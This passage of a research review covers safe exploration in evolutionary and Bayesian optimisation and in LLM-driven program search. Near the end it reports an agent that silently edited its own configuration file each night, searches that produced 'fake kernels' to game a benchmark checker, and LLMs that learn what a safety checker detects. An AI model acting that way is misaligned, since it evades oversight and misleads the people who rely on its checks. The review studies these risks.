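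| Method | Without lethal designs | With lethal designs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hill-climbers | 0.7434 | 0.6651 |
| Best of four randomly picked parents breeds | 0.7275 | 0.7072 |
| Only the top design breeds | 0.7207 | 0.7102 |
| Random designs | 0.6524 | 0.6320 |

The ranking of the three evolutionary methods reversed when tests could be lethal. When they could not, the hill-climbers did best, because each explored its own part of the landscape, and breeding only from the top design did worst. But breeding only from the top design lost the least when tests could be lethal.

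Caution works better because a lost unit reduces testing for the rest of the run. With no losses, 30 units can run 6,000 tests in 200 generations. They average about 2,600 if one test in 100 is lethal and about 600 if one in 20 is. With a conventional setup, the search on the most rugged and structured landscapes lost all its units after about 25 generations on average.

The hill-climbers take more of these risks. One that starts from a mediocre design, scoring not far above the lethal threshold, keeps testing changes to it even if another climber has found a much better design. Breeding from the top design is less risky because that design's score can fall furthest before reaching the threshold. Changing two bits at once or combining parents also lowered scores under lethality, since both produce offspring less like a design that has already survived. On a less rugged landscape, lethality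 lowered the hill-climbers' score much less, from 0.7334 to 0.7117.

However, the set-up favours caution because the lethal designs are also the low-scoring ones, so a search that moves towards the goal also gets safer. In problems like the double pendulum, where the best safe designs lie next to unsafe ones, breeding only from the top design could be the riskiest policy.

Because no method in the study bred from a lethal design, the results measure the harm from exposure to danger but don't show whether the lethal designs would have been useful stepping stones. A search could lose the capsule and still keep the software as a parent, but Allmendinger and Knowles didn't try this.

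For the same total number of tests, using many units over a few generations worked better than using a few units over many generations. In further experiments, a program that learned when to take risks did well by increasing randomness only near the end, and only if enough units were left. Losing a unit that late means losing few future tests.

### How far certified steps can go

Allmendinger and Knowles point out that if any untried design might be lethal, a search that allows only safe designs can't try anything new. To make progress, it needs a way to predict whether an untried design is safe from the ones it has tried. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this by assuming that similar designs are about equally safe. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several constraints and used it to tune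 a real quadrotor drone.

Let $g(a)$ be the safety margin of design $a$, where zero or more means safe. SafeOpt needs a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change from one design to another. If $L$ is 2 and a design has a margin of 6, every design within a distance of 3 must be safe. The search works like this:

1. Start with at least one design that is known to be safe.
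2. Fit a statistical model to the trials so far, which gives a likely range for each design's margin.
3. Use the bottom of that range and $L$ to certify nearby designs as safe.
4. Among the certified designs, consider those that might be the best and those that might allow further designs to be certified. Run the one with the most uncertain results, then return to step 2.

Suppose the search can measure margins to within an error of $\epsilon$. With a single constraint, one round of certification expands a set of safe designs $S$ to

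$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{a : g(a') - \epsilon - L\,\|a-a'\| \ge 0 \text{ for some } a' \in S\}$$

where $\|a-a'\|$ is the distance between two designs. The reachable set is what results from repeating this without end from the initial safe designs $S_0$:

$$\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0) = \lim_{n\to\infty} R_\epsilon^{\,n}(S_0)$$

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, then with a probability the user chooses in advance, every trial is safe and the search finds a design within $\epsilon$ of the best one in the reachable set after a finite number of trials. Their bound on the number of trials grows with the size of the reachable set and the precision required. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted this kind of guarantee for selective discovery, but it doesn't cover safe designs outside the reachable set.

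A controller with a single setting from 0 to 10 shows what that can exclude. Suppose a setting is safe when its safety margin is at least 0. The margin is 2 at setting 2 and falls by 1 for each unit away from it, so settings from 0 to 4 are safe. The margin drops to −1 at setting 5 and rises back to 2 at setting 8, so settings from 6 to 10 are also safe. The best performance is 6 points in the left safe region and 10 in the right.

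SafeOpt starts at setting 2 with $L = 2$. If we ignore measurement error, the margin of 2 there lets it certify every setting up to 3. The margin at 3 is 1, which lets it certify settings up to 3.5, and the next steps reach 3.75 and 3.875. The search approaches 4 but never passes it. It ends with the 6-point design, although setting 8 performs better and is just as safe as the starting point.

A smaller $L$ can't solve this if it is still a valid limit. Each certificate covers every design within some distance, and all those designs have to be safe, so no certificate can extend across an unsafe gap.

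The jump over a forbidden design in the bit-string example worked because a program could check the new design before running it. When only a trial can reveal danger, the jump risks running an unsafe design. Breeding from the forbidden design without running it doesn't help, because its offspring still need to be certified safe before they can run. SafeOpt doesn't breed designs and can consider any design, but it still misses the better region, only because it can't run uncertified designs.

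#### What if the smoothness estimate is wrong?

In the example, the true limit on the rate of change is 1. If someone set $L$ to 0.5, the first trial would certify everything up to setting 6, including the unsafe settings between 4 and 6. Too high a value restricts the search more than safety requires. With $L = 20$ and settings 0.1 apart, the first trial certifies only 1.9 and 2.1. Their margins of 1.9 certify designs within a distance of 0.095, which is less than the 0.1 gap to the next setting, so the search stops.

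*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to obtain reliable smoothness limits for an unknown system, and proposes estimating them from the trials. It adds that behaviour is likely to be least smooth in unsafe areas, so a single limit for the whole space would make the search too cautious in the safe area. The algorithm therefore also estimates separate limits for small regions around the tested designs.

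*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) certifies designs from measured margins, a noise limit and a Lipschitz limit $L$, and uses the statistical model only to choose what to try next. If the noise limit and $L$ are right, errors in that model can waste trials but can't make the search run an unsafe design.

#### Recent versions keep the same limit

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still guarantees only that the search finds the best design in the reachable set. The algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also runs only designs in a safe set that grows from a known starting point. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies the approach to mobile networks, warns that a poor starting set and cautious settings can keep the search in its initial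 region.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that learning how a system behaves and enlarging its safe zone depend on each other, so its method alternates between the two. This may help a search explore the region it is already in more fully, but the search still can't collect data from a region it can't enter safely.

### Crossing a gap by stopping in time

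SafeOpt either runs a trial in full or doesn't run it at all. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-stage algorithm that uses the fact that someone can often interrupt a robot before it fails.

1. Run SafeOpt from the known safe controller.
2. Start safe controllers from different positions and speeds, to learn which situations they can recover from.
3. Try controllers from anywhere in the search space, including uncertified ones. If the robot reaches the edge of the situations it can recover from, switch to a backup controller that can handle them.

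If an uncertified controller finishes its trial without interruption, it is safe, and the search can use SafeOpt to explore the region around it. In the one-setting example, GoSafe could try setting 8 directly. It could also start running setting 5, which is unsafe, and stop before it caused harm.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real pendulum that a rotating arm has to keep upright. They ran the SafeOpt stage for 20 trials and the second stage for 100, then began the wider search. The backup controller interrupted most of the trials in that search, but the search eventually found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. On the same pendulum, a standard method that discourages failures but allows them found a similar controller more than 100 trials sooner, after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run and 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

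The method also depends on close monitoring, a backup that works from wherever the trial stops, and a switch to that backup before the harm occurs. If the best controller has to pass through situations with no known recovery, GoSafe will interrupt it, and the trials may never show that it was safe. The method seems a poor fit for harms that nobody can undo halfway through, such as those from a drug that a patient has already swallowed.

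GoSafe has to explore a grid of possible states, which becomes impractical for machines with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this step by taking its backups from ordinary safe trials. A controller that completes a safe run can serve as a backup from every state it passed through, because what happens next depends only on the current state. On a seven-jointed robot arm, whose safe controllers form separate regions, GoSafeOpt performed considerably better than SafeOpt.

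GoSafeOpt still needs a limit on how far the system can move between measurements. The safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle, must also apply at each moment. It can't be a limit on total damage over a whole run, because a trial might use up most of that limit before the backup takes over.

Another way to reach separate regions is to accept more risk. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) classifies designs by an optimistic estimate of their safety. The paper's formula implies that, with a truly optimistic estimate, each design's guaranteed chance of being safe is below 50%, though its actual chance may be higher. If the user requires a higher guaranteed chance, the method goes back to a cautious estimate.

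### Evolutionary algorithms that screen their offspring

Researchers in evolutionary computation were among the first to study this problem, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). In 2009, Kaji, Ikeda and Kita proposed violation avoidance, which checks each offspring before running it. If the most similar design already tested was unsafe, the program discards the offspring and generates another. The method only needs to know whether each tested design was safe, but it doesn't guarantee that the offspring it runs will be safe.

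*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) compared violation avoidance with SafeOpt, three SafeOpt variants and an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety. One test problem has two settings and four peaks, one in each quarter of the map. Designs that score below a threshold are unsafe. When the threshold is low, safe paths connect three of the peaks, including the best one, but when it is high, unsafe designs surround all four. Each method had 20 runs of 100 trials.

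When every starting design was near the peak that is always isolated, no method reached the best peak at either threshold. With starting designs from two other peaks, violation avoidance could find the best peak when all four were isolated, but SafeOpt and its variants could not.

The layout may explain this result. One starting peak had the right value for the first setting, and the other had the right value for the second. The algorithm combines parents by taking each setting from one or the other, so two safe parents can produce an offspring close to the best peak. The search can then cross an unsafe gap without an unsafe parent, but it does so by running a design that nobody has certified.

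When Kim and colleagues ended each run at its first unsafe trial, violation avoidance did extremely badly on this problem because it usually ran an unsafe trial early. Two SafeOpt variants that don't use $L$ then did best. The original SafeOpt improved little even when runs could continue after an unsafe trial. Kim and colleagues suspect that its value of $L$ was too high, because they had estimated it over the whole map, including steep areas at the edges.

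*CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) adapts CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that generates designs from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the better ones. The safe version estimates $L$ from recent trials and replaces any design outside the certified area with a nearby one inside it. If unsafe trials still occur, it raises its estimate of $L$. For example, when half of the designs in a round are unsafe, the estimate roughly triples and the certified distances shrink to about a third.

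In one test, half of the search space was unsafe. Over 50 runs, the median number of unsafe trials was zero on all four problems, with either 5 or 20 settings. Avoiding unsafe designs usually slowed the search, which needed almost twice as many trials on one problem with 20 settings. In another test, poorly performing designs were unsafe, and the algorithm ran some of them early in the search on two problems with 20 settings. Uchida and colleagues attribute this to the predictor having too little data. The first test doesn't show whether the algorithm could cross a gap between safe regions, because all its safe designs were in a single region.

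Safe CMA-ES treats unsafe parents in almost the opposite way to FI-2Pop. It replaces any design that it predicts is unsafe before that design can influence the next round. An unsafe design can act as a parent only if the method fails to predict that it is unsafe and runs it, so the harm comes first. The design's score can then help to shape the next round.

### Using simulators and predictors instead of trials

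An accurate simulator can make FI-2Pop usable again. If simulated falls match real ones, a program can measure how badly a controller fails and breed it towards safety without risking a robot. A learned predictor can do the same with less certainty. It can estimate the size of a violation if it is trained on graded measurements. With only yes-or-no results, it can just classify designs, although its estimated probability of failure might serve as a rough measure of how far a design is from being feasible.

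A search with unsafe parents would use the predictor both to rank those parents and to decide which offspring may run. Ranking errors do fairly little harm, because the parents never run and a poor choice only wastes some offspring. Wrongly clearing an offspring to run can destroy equipment, so it would make sense to apply a stricter standard when approving trials than when choosing parents.

However, breeding from unsafe parents also makes the second job harder. Suppose a predictor clears 95% of safe offspring and 2% of unsafe ones, and that 90% of the offspring of safe parents are safe, compared with 10% of the offspring of unsafe parents. The table shows the results for 10,000 offspring from each kind of parent.

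| Parents | Safe offspring run | Unsafe offspring run | Share of runs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,550 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Unsafe | 950 | 180 | 16% |

The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, but a trial is about 70 times as likely to be unsafe when the parents are unsafe. The percentages are invented, but the problem arises whenever unsafe parents have more unsafe offspring. It may be worse for complex designs. Kononova and colleagues note that if each of $n$ settings has a probability $p$ of breaking its limit, the chance that a design breaks at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 24 settings, as in the walking robot's gaits, a 2% chance for each setting means that 38% of designs break a limit.

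The predictor may also have the least data on the unsafe parents it has to rank. A safe optimiser can largely ignore what happens deep in the unsafe region, since it will never run anything there. The predictor has to estimate behaviour in that region from safe trials, and the behaviour there may be less smooth. Its estimates are likely to be worst for badly unsafe designs, which were the useful stepping stones in the knapsack example. Interrupted trials like those in GoSafe could supply some of the missing data, because they show how an uncertified design behaves before it reaches danger.

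There is little direct evidence on whether unsafe parents are worth these risks. A useful test would compare the walking robot's imagined archive with a version that deletes any gait the model predicts is unsafe, and count the discoveries and unsafe trials with each.

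## Do these findings carry over to search driven by language models?

In the searches described so far, new designs mostly come from random changes to old ones. Many recent systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, instead use a large language model (LLM), which receives a parent program, its score and often a few other programs, and writes a new version. The LLM can change many parts at once. If a program fails, the LLM can use the error message without anyone running the program again. Both abilities could reduce the search's need for forbidden intermediate programs. The evidence suggests that they do for programs that are merely broken, but nobody appears to have tested this for unsafe ones.

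### Changing several things at once

Suppose a program calls the same function in ten places, and an improvement requires that function to take an extra input. Changing only the function breaks all ten calls. A search that makes random changes would have to pass through a series of broken programs or happen to make all eleven changes at once. An LLM can make them in a single edit because it can predict which changes belong together. In the bit-string example, jumping over a forbidden design took many tries only because the right flips had to happen together by chance. But an LLM has this advantage only when it can predict which changes are needed, and it may be unable to do so for the most surprising discoveries.

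*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a $28 search that broke ten records on Packomania, which lists the best known ways to pack circles. The search kept only its best program and had a language model rewrite the entire program at each step. According to the paper, full rewrites allow structural changes that piecemeal edits can't make, such as starting from a regular lattice instead of random positions. The search never built on a weaker program, so it broke those records without any low-scoring stepping stones. However, its progress on a fixed set of targets soon levelled off, and the paper suggests that a population of programs might explore more widely.

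Du, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) compared large and small steps directly in *AdaExplore*. Their system writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and tries to make them faster than a reference version. In one traced run, one large rewrite raised the speed from 0.85 to 1.91 times the reference and another raised it from 2.42 to 3.61 times, while each small edit added much less. Across the whole benchmark, though, the system reached 2.63 times the reference speed with both kinds of step, 2.60 without large rewrites, and only 2.35 without small edits. Du and colleagues think large rewrites mattered little because the system was already developing several lines of kernels in parallel.

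Other studies suggest that LLMs use large jumps less than they could. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that good runs tend to make frequent small improvements and few big breakthroughs.

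An LLM's large changes may also keep producing the same program structures. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had LLMs change small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that the chain had already visited. Ordinary random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The chains had no archive and no selection, so the problem may be milder in a system that has both. But the ability to make large changes won't help the search reach an unusual structure that the LLM never proposes.

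### What happens to programs that fail

Many systems discard programs that fail their checks. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), where the programs determine what an LLM drops from its working memory, only about 12% of new programs passed the checks and entered the archive. The system in *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) rejects bad programs with checks that need little compute before it uses any GPU time, so many failures never get a full run.

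*EvoViM* (2026) contains a rare record of a search discarding forbidden designs that scored well. It evolves programs for agents that work from images, and rejected 92 of 161 candidates. Ninety of those scored no better than their parents. The other two, on a card-matching task, beat their parents by 5.6 and 18.1 points but broke a rule against malformed requests and fallback actions. A later candidate gained 38.9 points and became the final program. In this case, the search still found a better program after discarding two promising candidates, though keeping them might have led to an even better one, or to the same one sooner.

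Other systems repair failures. In Lange, Imajuku and Cetin's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), the LLM gets feedback on an invalid edit and tries again. Gurkan and colleagues showed the LLM both the failed program and the reason it failed, and allowed up to five retries. The failed program then briefly serves as a parent, much like the broken floor plans that FI-MAP-Elites repaired during mutation.

Repair can matter a great deal. *Semantics-Guided Automatic Tensorization for Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that rewrites algorithms to run on parallel hardware. Removing its repair agent was one of the two most damaging changes the study tried. But the failures it repairs are mostly slips in otherwise sound programs, such as calling a function that doesn't exist. An unsafe program may work as written, and its danger may come from the same feature that makes it useful.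 Even with ordinary bugs, *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that further attempts at repair are unlikely to help once a coding agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis.

A third approach discards the failed program but keeps a lesson from it. In *EPOCH* (2026), a teacher model is given failed programs, each with a line on why it failed, and writes hints for the next attempt. The LLM that makes the attempt is given the hints but not the programs. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) stores each failure as a short structured record, so that a research project tries a failed route only once.

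### Can a lesson replace a failed parent?

FI-2Pop can cross a forbidden region by breeding new designs from parents inside it. A lesson, by contrast, is usually an instruction to the LLM about what to avoid, which steers the search away from that region. Lessons could therefore help a search produce more valid designs while making it less likely to find a route through invalid ones.

Du and colleagues' experiments show signs of both effects. Their system first attempts 200 practice tasks and turns recurring errors into a list of 78 rules about, for example, which operations the programming language does not support. They added these rules to two simpler methods. Parallel sampling writes each kernel from scratch, so it never builds on a failed one. Iterative refinement always edits the previous kernel, even if it failed. The table shows the average speed of the best kernel after 50 steps,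 relative to the reference.

| Method | Simpler tasks, no rules | Simpler tasks, rules | Harder tasks, no rules | Harder tasks, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 1.69 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Iterative refinement | 1.96 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 1.16 |

On the simpler tasks, parallel sampling without the rules found a working kernel in 87% of runs, compared with 100% for iterative refinement. With the rules, which are a list of lessons, parallel sampling also reached 100%. So sampling with the rules was as reliable at finding a first working kernel as refining failed ones. Refinement still produced faster kernels, but it also builds on kernels that work, so its lead can't be attributed to building on failed ones.

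On the harder tasks, the rules made refinement worse. The share of runs that produced a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference fell from 24% to 10%. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks need changes to the overall design, but the rules encouraged cautious edits. This is the closest thing to a measured case of prohibitions making an LLM-driven search too conservative. However, the effect appeared in only one of the two methods, and the full system used the same rules and reached 1.56 on the harder tasks.

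The value of lessons also varies between tasks. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), where an LLM reconstructs programs from examples of their inputs and outputs, removing feedback about errors cut the pass rate on geometry problems from 61% to 50% but made almost no difference on algorithm problems.

The main limitation for safety is that most of these error messages come only from running a program. A GPU kernel that crashes does little damage, but a robot controller may wreck the robot before anyone learns why it was unsafe. An LLM can make each failure more informative, so the search may need fewer of them, but the first failure still happens. The practice tasks are a partial solution, since the rules learned there also helped on new tasks. Researchers might similarly collect lessons in a simulator or an isolated environment, as long as the dangerous failures there resemble the real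 ones.

### Filtering out broken models and impossible tasks

The designs in a search can also be LLMs. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* describes AC/DC, which evolves a population of LLMs alongside the tasks that test them. It makes new models by blending the weights of two parent models and adding random noise. This is closer to traditional evolution than to an LLM rewriting a program, because no step uses error messages to work out how to fix a bad blend.

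Some of the resulting models produce gibberish. AC/DC gives each new model three random tasks, asks another LLM whether the answers are coherent, and discards the model if they are not. A large "scientist" LLM writes the tasks. If the code that scores a task doesn't compile, this LLM gets the error and corrects the code. If no model can solve a finished task, AC/DC replaces the task with its parent.

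The main measure is coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a selected group answers correctly. Removing the gibberish filter lowered coverage by 2.46 percentage points for groups of three models and 1.18 points for groups of eight. Removing the selection for quality and diversity lowered it slightly less, by 2.39 and 0.88 points.

AC/DC's way of measuring diversity may explain why the filter matters so much. It favours models whose pattern of successes differs from those of better models. A model that fails every task differs greatly from models that solve most of them, so without a filter a broken model can score well on diversity.

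This is direct evidence that a death penalty can improve LLM evolution. But the version without the filter let broken models compete with working ones for the same places, as in the Chromaria worlds with no test, so the result doesn't show whether a separate population of broken models would help. Also, a model that produces gibberish is almost useless, whereas an unsafe model may be highly capable.

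### How much do constraints cost?

Hughes and colleagues treat safety and open-endedness as problems to solve together. Their definition of open-endedness supports this to some extent, because it requires an observer's predictions to improve over time, and anyone overseeing a system needs their predictions to improve in the same way.

In *Position*, the conference version of their earlier paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) call for constraints that adapt as the system changes, so that it stays creative. They suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe, and using LLMs to judge novelty and risk where nobody can write a formula for them. They also suggest limiting how much successive designs may differ, and adding safety to the minimal criterion in MCC. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery.

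Sheth and colleagues do not test these research directions. Two of the directions would remove some of what makes LLM-driven search different. A search that must stay close to known safe designs can't use an LLM's ability to make large changes and, like SafeOpt, can't cross an unsafe gap.

Sheth and colleagues also describe a more sceptical position, that safety mechanisms for open-ended systems may be either ineffective or so restrictive that they defeat the purpose. Stanley has similarly remarked that more safety means less exploration. Sheth and colleagues reply that studying risks early can preserve the benefits of these systems. That may be true, but it doesn't establish whether a particular constraint blocks discoveries.

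Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also evolved GPU kernels in *EvoEngineer*, and their results provide some evidence on the size of the trade-off. They gave the LLM different amounts of guidance and measured the share of kernels that worked and the median speed-up over the starting kernels.

| Information given to the LLM | GPT-4.1: valid | GPT-4.1: speed-up | DeepSeek-V3.1: valid | DeepSeek-V3.1: speed-up |
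|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 52.2% | 1.66 | 48.6% | 1.47 |
| Task and insights | 60.0% | 1.60 | 63.4% | 1.59 |
| Task, insights and earlier good kernels | 69.8% | 1.20 | 68.1% | 1.20 |

Adding insights from earlier attempts made many more kernels valid with little or no loss of speed. Adding earlier kernels raised validity further, but most of the speed-up disappeared. If safety constraints behave in the same way, the first gains in safety may reduce performance only slightly, and later gains may reduce it much more. The comparison is only suggestive, because the version with earlier kernels also kept several top kernels instead of one. Validity also measures how often the LLM avoids mistakes, which is different from forbidding a class of designs.

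### What unsafe parents could cost

#### Offspring may inherit the hazard

An unsafe parent can pass on any hazard that the feasibility check doesn't cover. In LLM-driven search, an unsafe program could also spread a hazard to the offspring of safe parents, because ShinkaEvolve and similar systems show the LLM other programs from the archive for inspiration.

Deleting dangerous code may not remove it for good either. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a typical run were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same family of programs. The median gap between deletion and return was five rounds. They didn't look for harmful code, but a dangerous line could presumably also return. A safety check therefore has to cover each new program in full, even if its parent passed.

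Small losses of safety can also build up. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested LLMs before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Every model became less safe, and measurements taken every ten steps in one system showed a gradual decline. The study had no separate population of unsafe parents, so safety can erode even when nobody deliberately keeps unsafe versions. The results also suggest that comparing each version with the one before is not enough, and that each version needs to meet a fixed standard. If a rule allows a 1% loss of safety per step, 50 steps can remove about 40% of it.

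Sheth and colleagues mention a reported case outside the laboratory in which an agent built with OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People didn't notice the change in its behaviour until two weeks later.

#### Search finds the checker's mistakes

A search that selects designs for passing a test will also select designs that exploit faults in the test. *CudaForge* (2025) reports "fake kernels" among the published results of another system, CUDA-L1. These appeared to perform well, but many contained no GPU code of their own and passed the task to the standard software. Pelleriti and colleagues found a related problem in programming contests, where two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, a program scored better on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones.

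Retries increase the risk that an unsafe program passes the safety checker. Suppose the checker passes 2% of unsafe programs, and an LLM gets one attempt and five retries. If all six versions are unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 11%. The real risk could be higher, because the LLM can use each rejection to infer what the checker detects. An infeasible population near the boundary would produce many borderline programs. One precaution is to keep a second checker out of the search and use it only to decide which programs may run.

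#### A store of dangerous designs can leak

A stored program can itself be dangerous, because anyone who copies a harmful one can run it, whereas a stored gait does no harm until somebody loads it into a robot. An archive that keeps harmful programs as parents therefore needs protection that an archive of unplayable game levels does not. Storing lessons instead of programs would reduce this risk, but a precise account of what made a program dangerous could still help someone rebuild it. The search would also lose the code that makes an infeasible parent useful.

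### Which findings have been tested?

Experiments with coding agents provide some evidence that archives are useful in general, but they don't separate the effect of weak ancestors from that of ordinary selection. Several LLM-driven searches have also made progress while discarding every failure, as MCC did. AC/DC goes further by comparing versions with and without a filter.

The case for keeping infeasible parents in LLM-driven search still rests on analogy. No published study appears to have compared an LLM-driven search that keeps failed programs in a separate population with one that discards them. Nor does any appear to have repeated Covert's Avida replays in such a search to test whether a failed program was necessary for a later success. Failed parents could be less useful to LLMs, which can get from one working program to another without going through broken ones, or more useful,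 because an LLM can recognise a good idea in a program that doesn't work.

The tools for such an experiment already exist. Pelleriti and colleagues have published the full records of their runs, which include 10,672 programs and their parents. They have also published software that can recreate a point in a search and try a different choice. For a safety test, researchers could forbid something harmless that a checker can detect from the code, such as any attempt to open a network connection. Without executing any forbidden program, they could then run three versions of the same search, which discard these programs, keep them as parents for new ones, or keep only written lessons from them.
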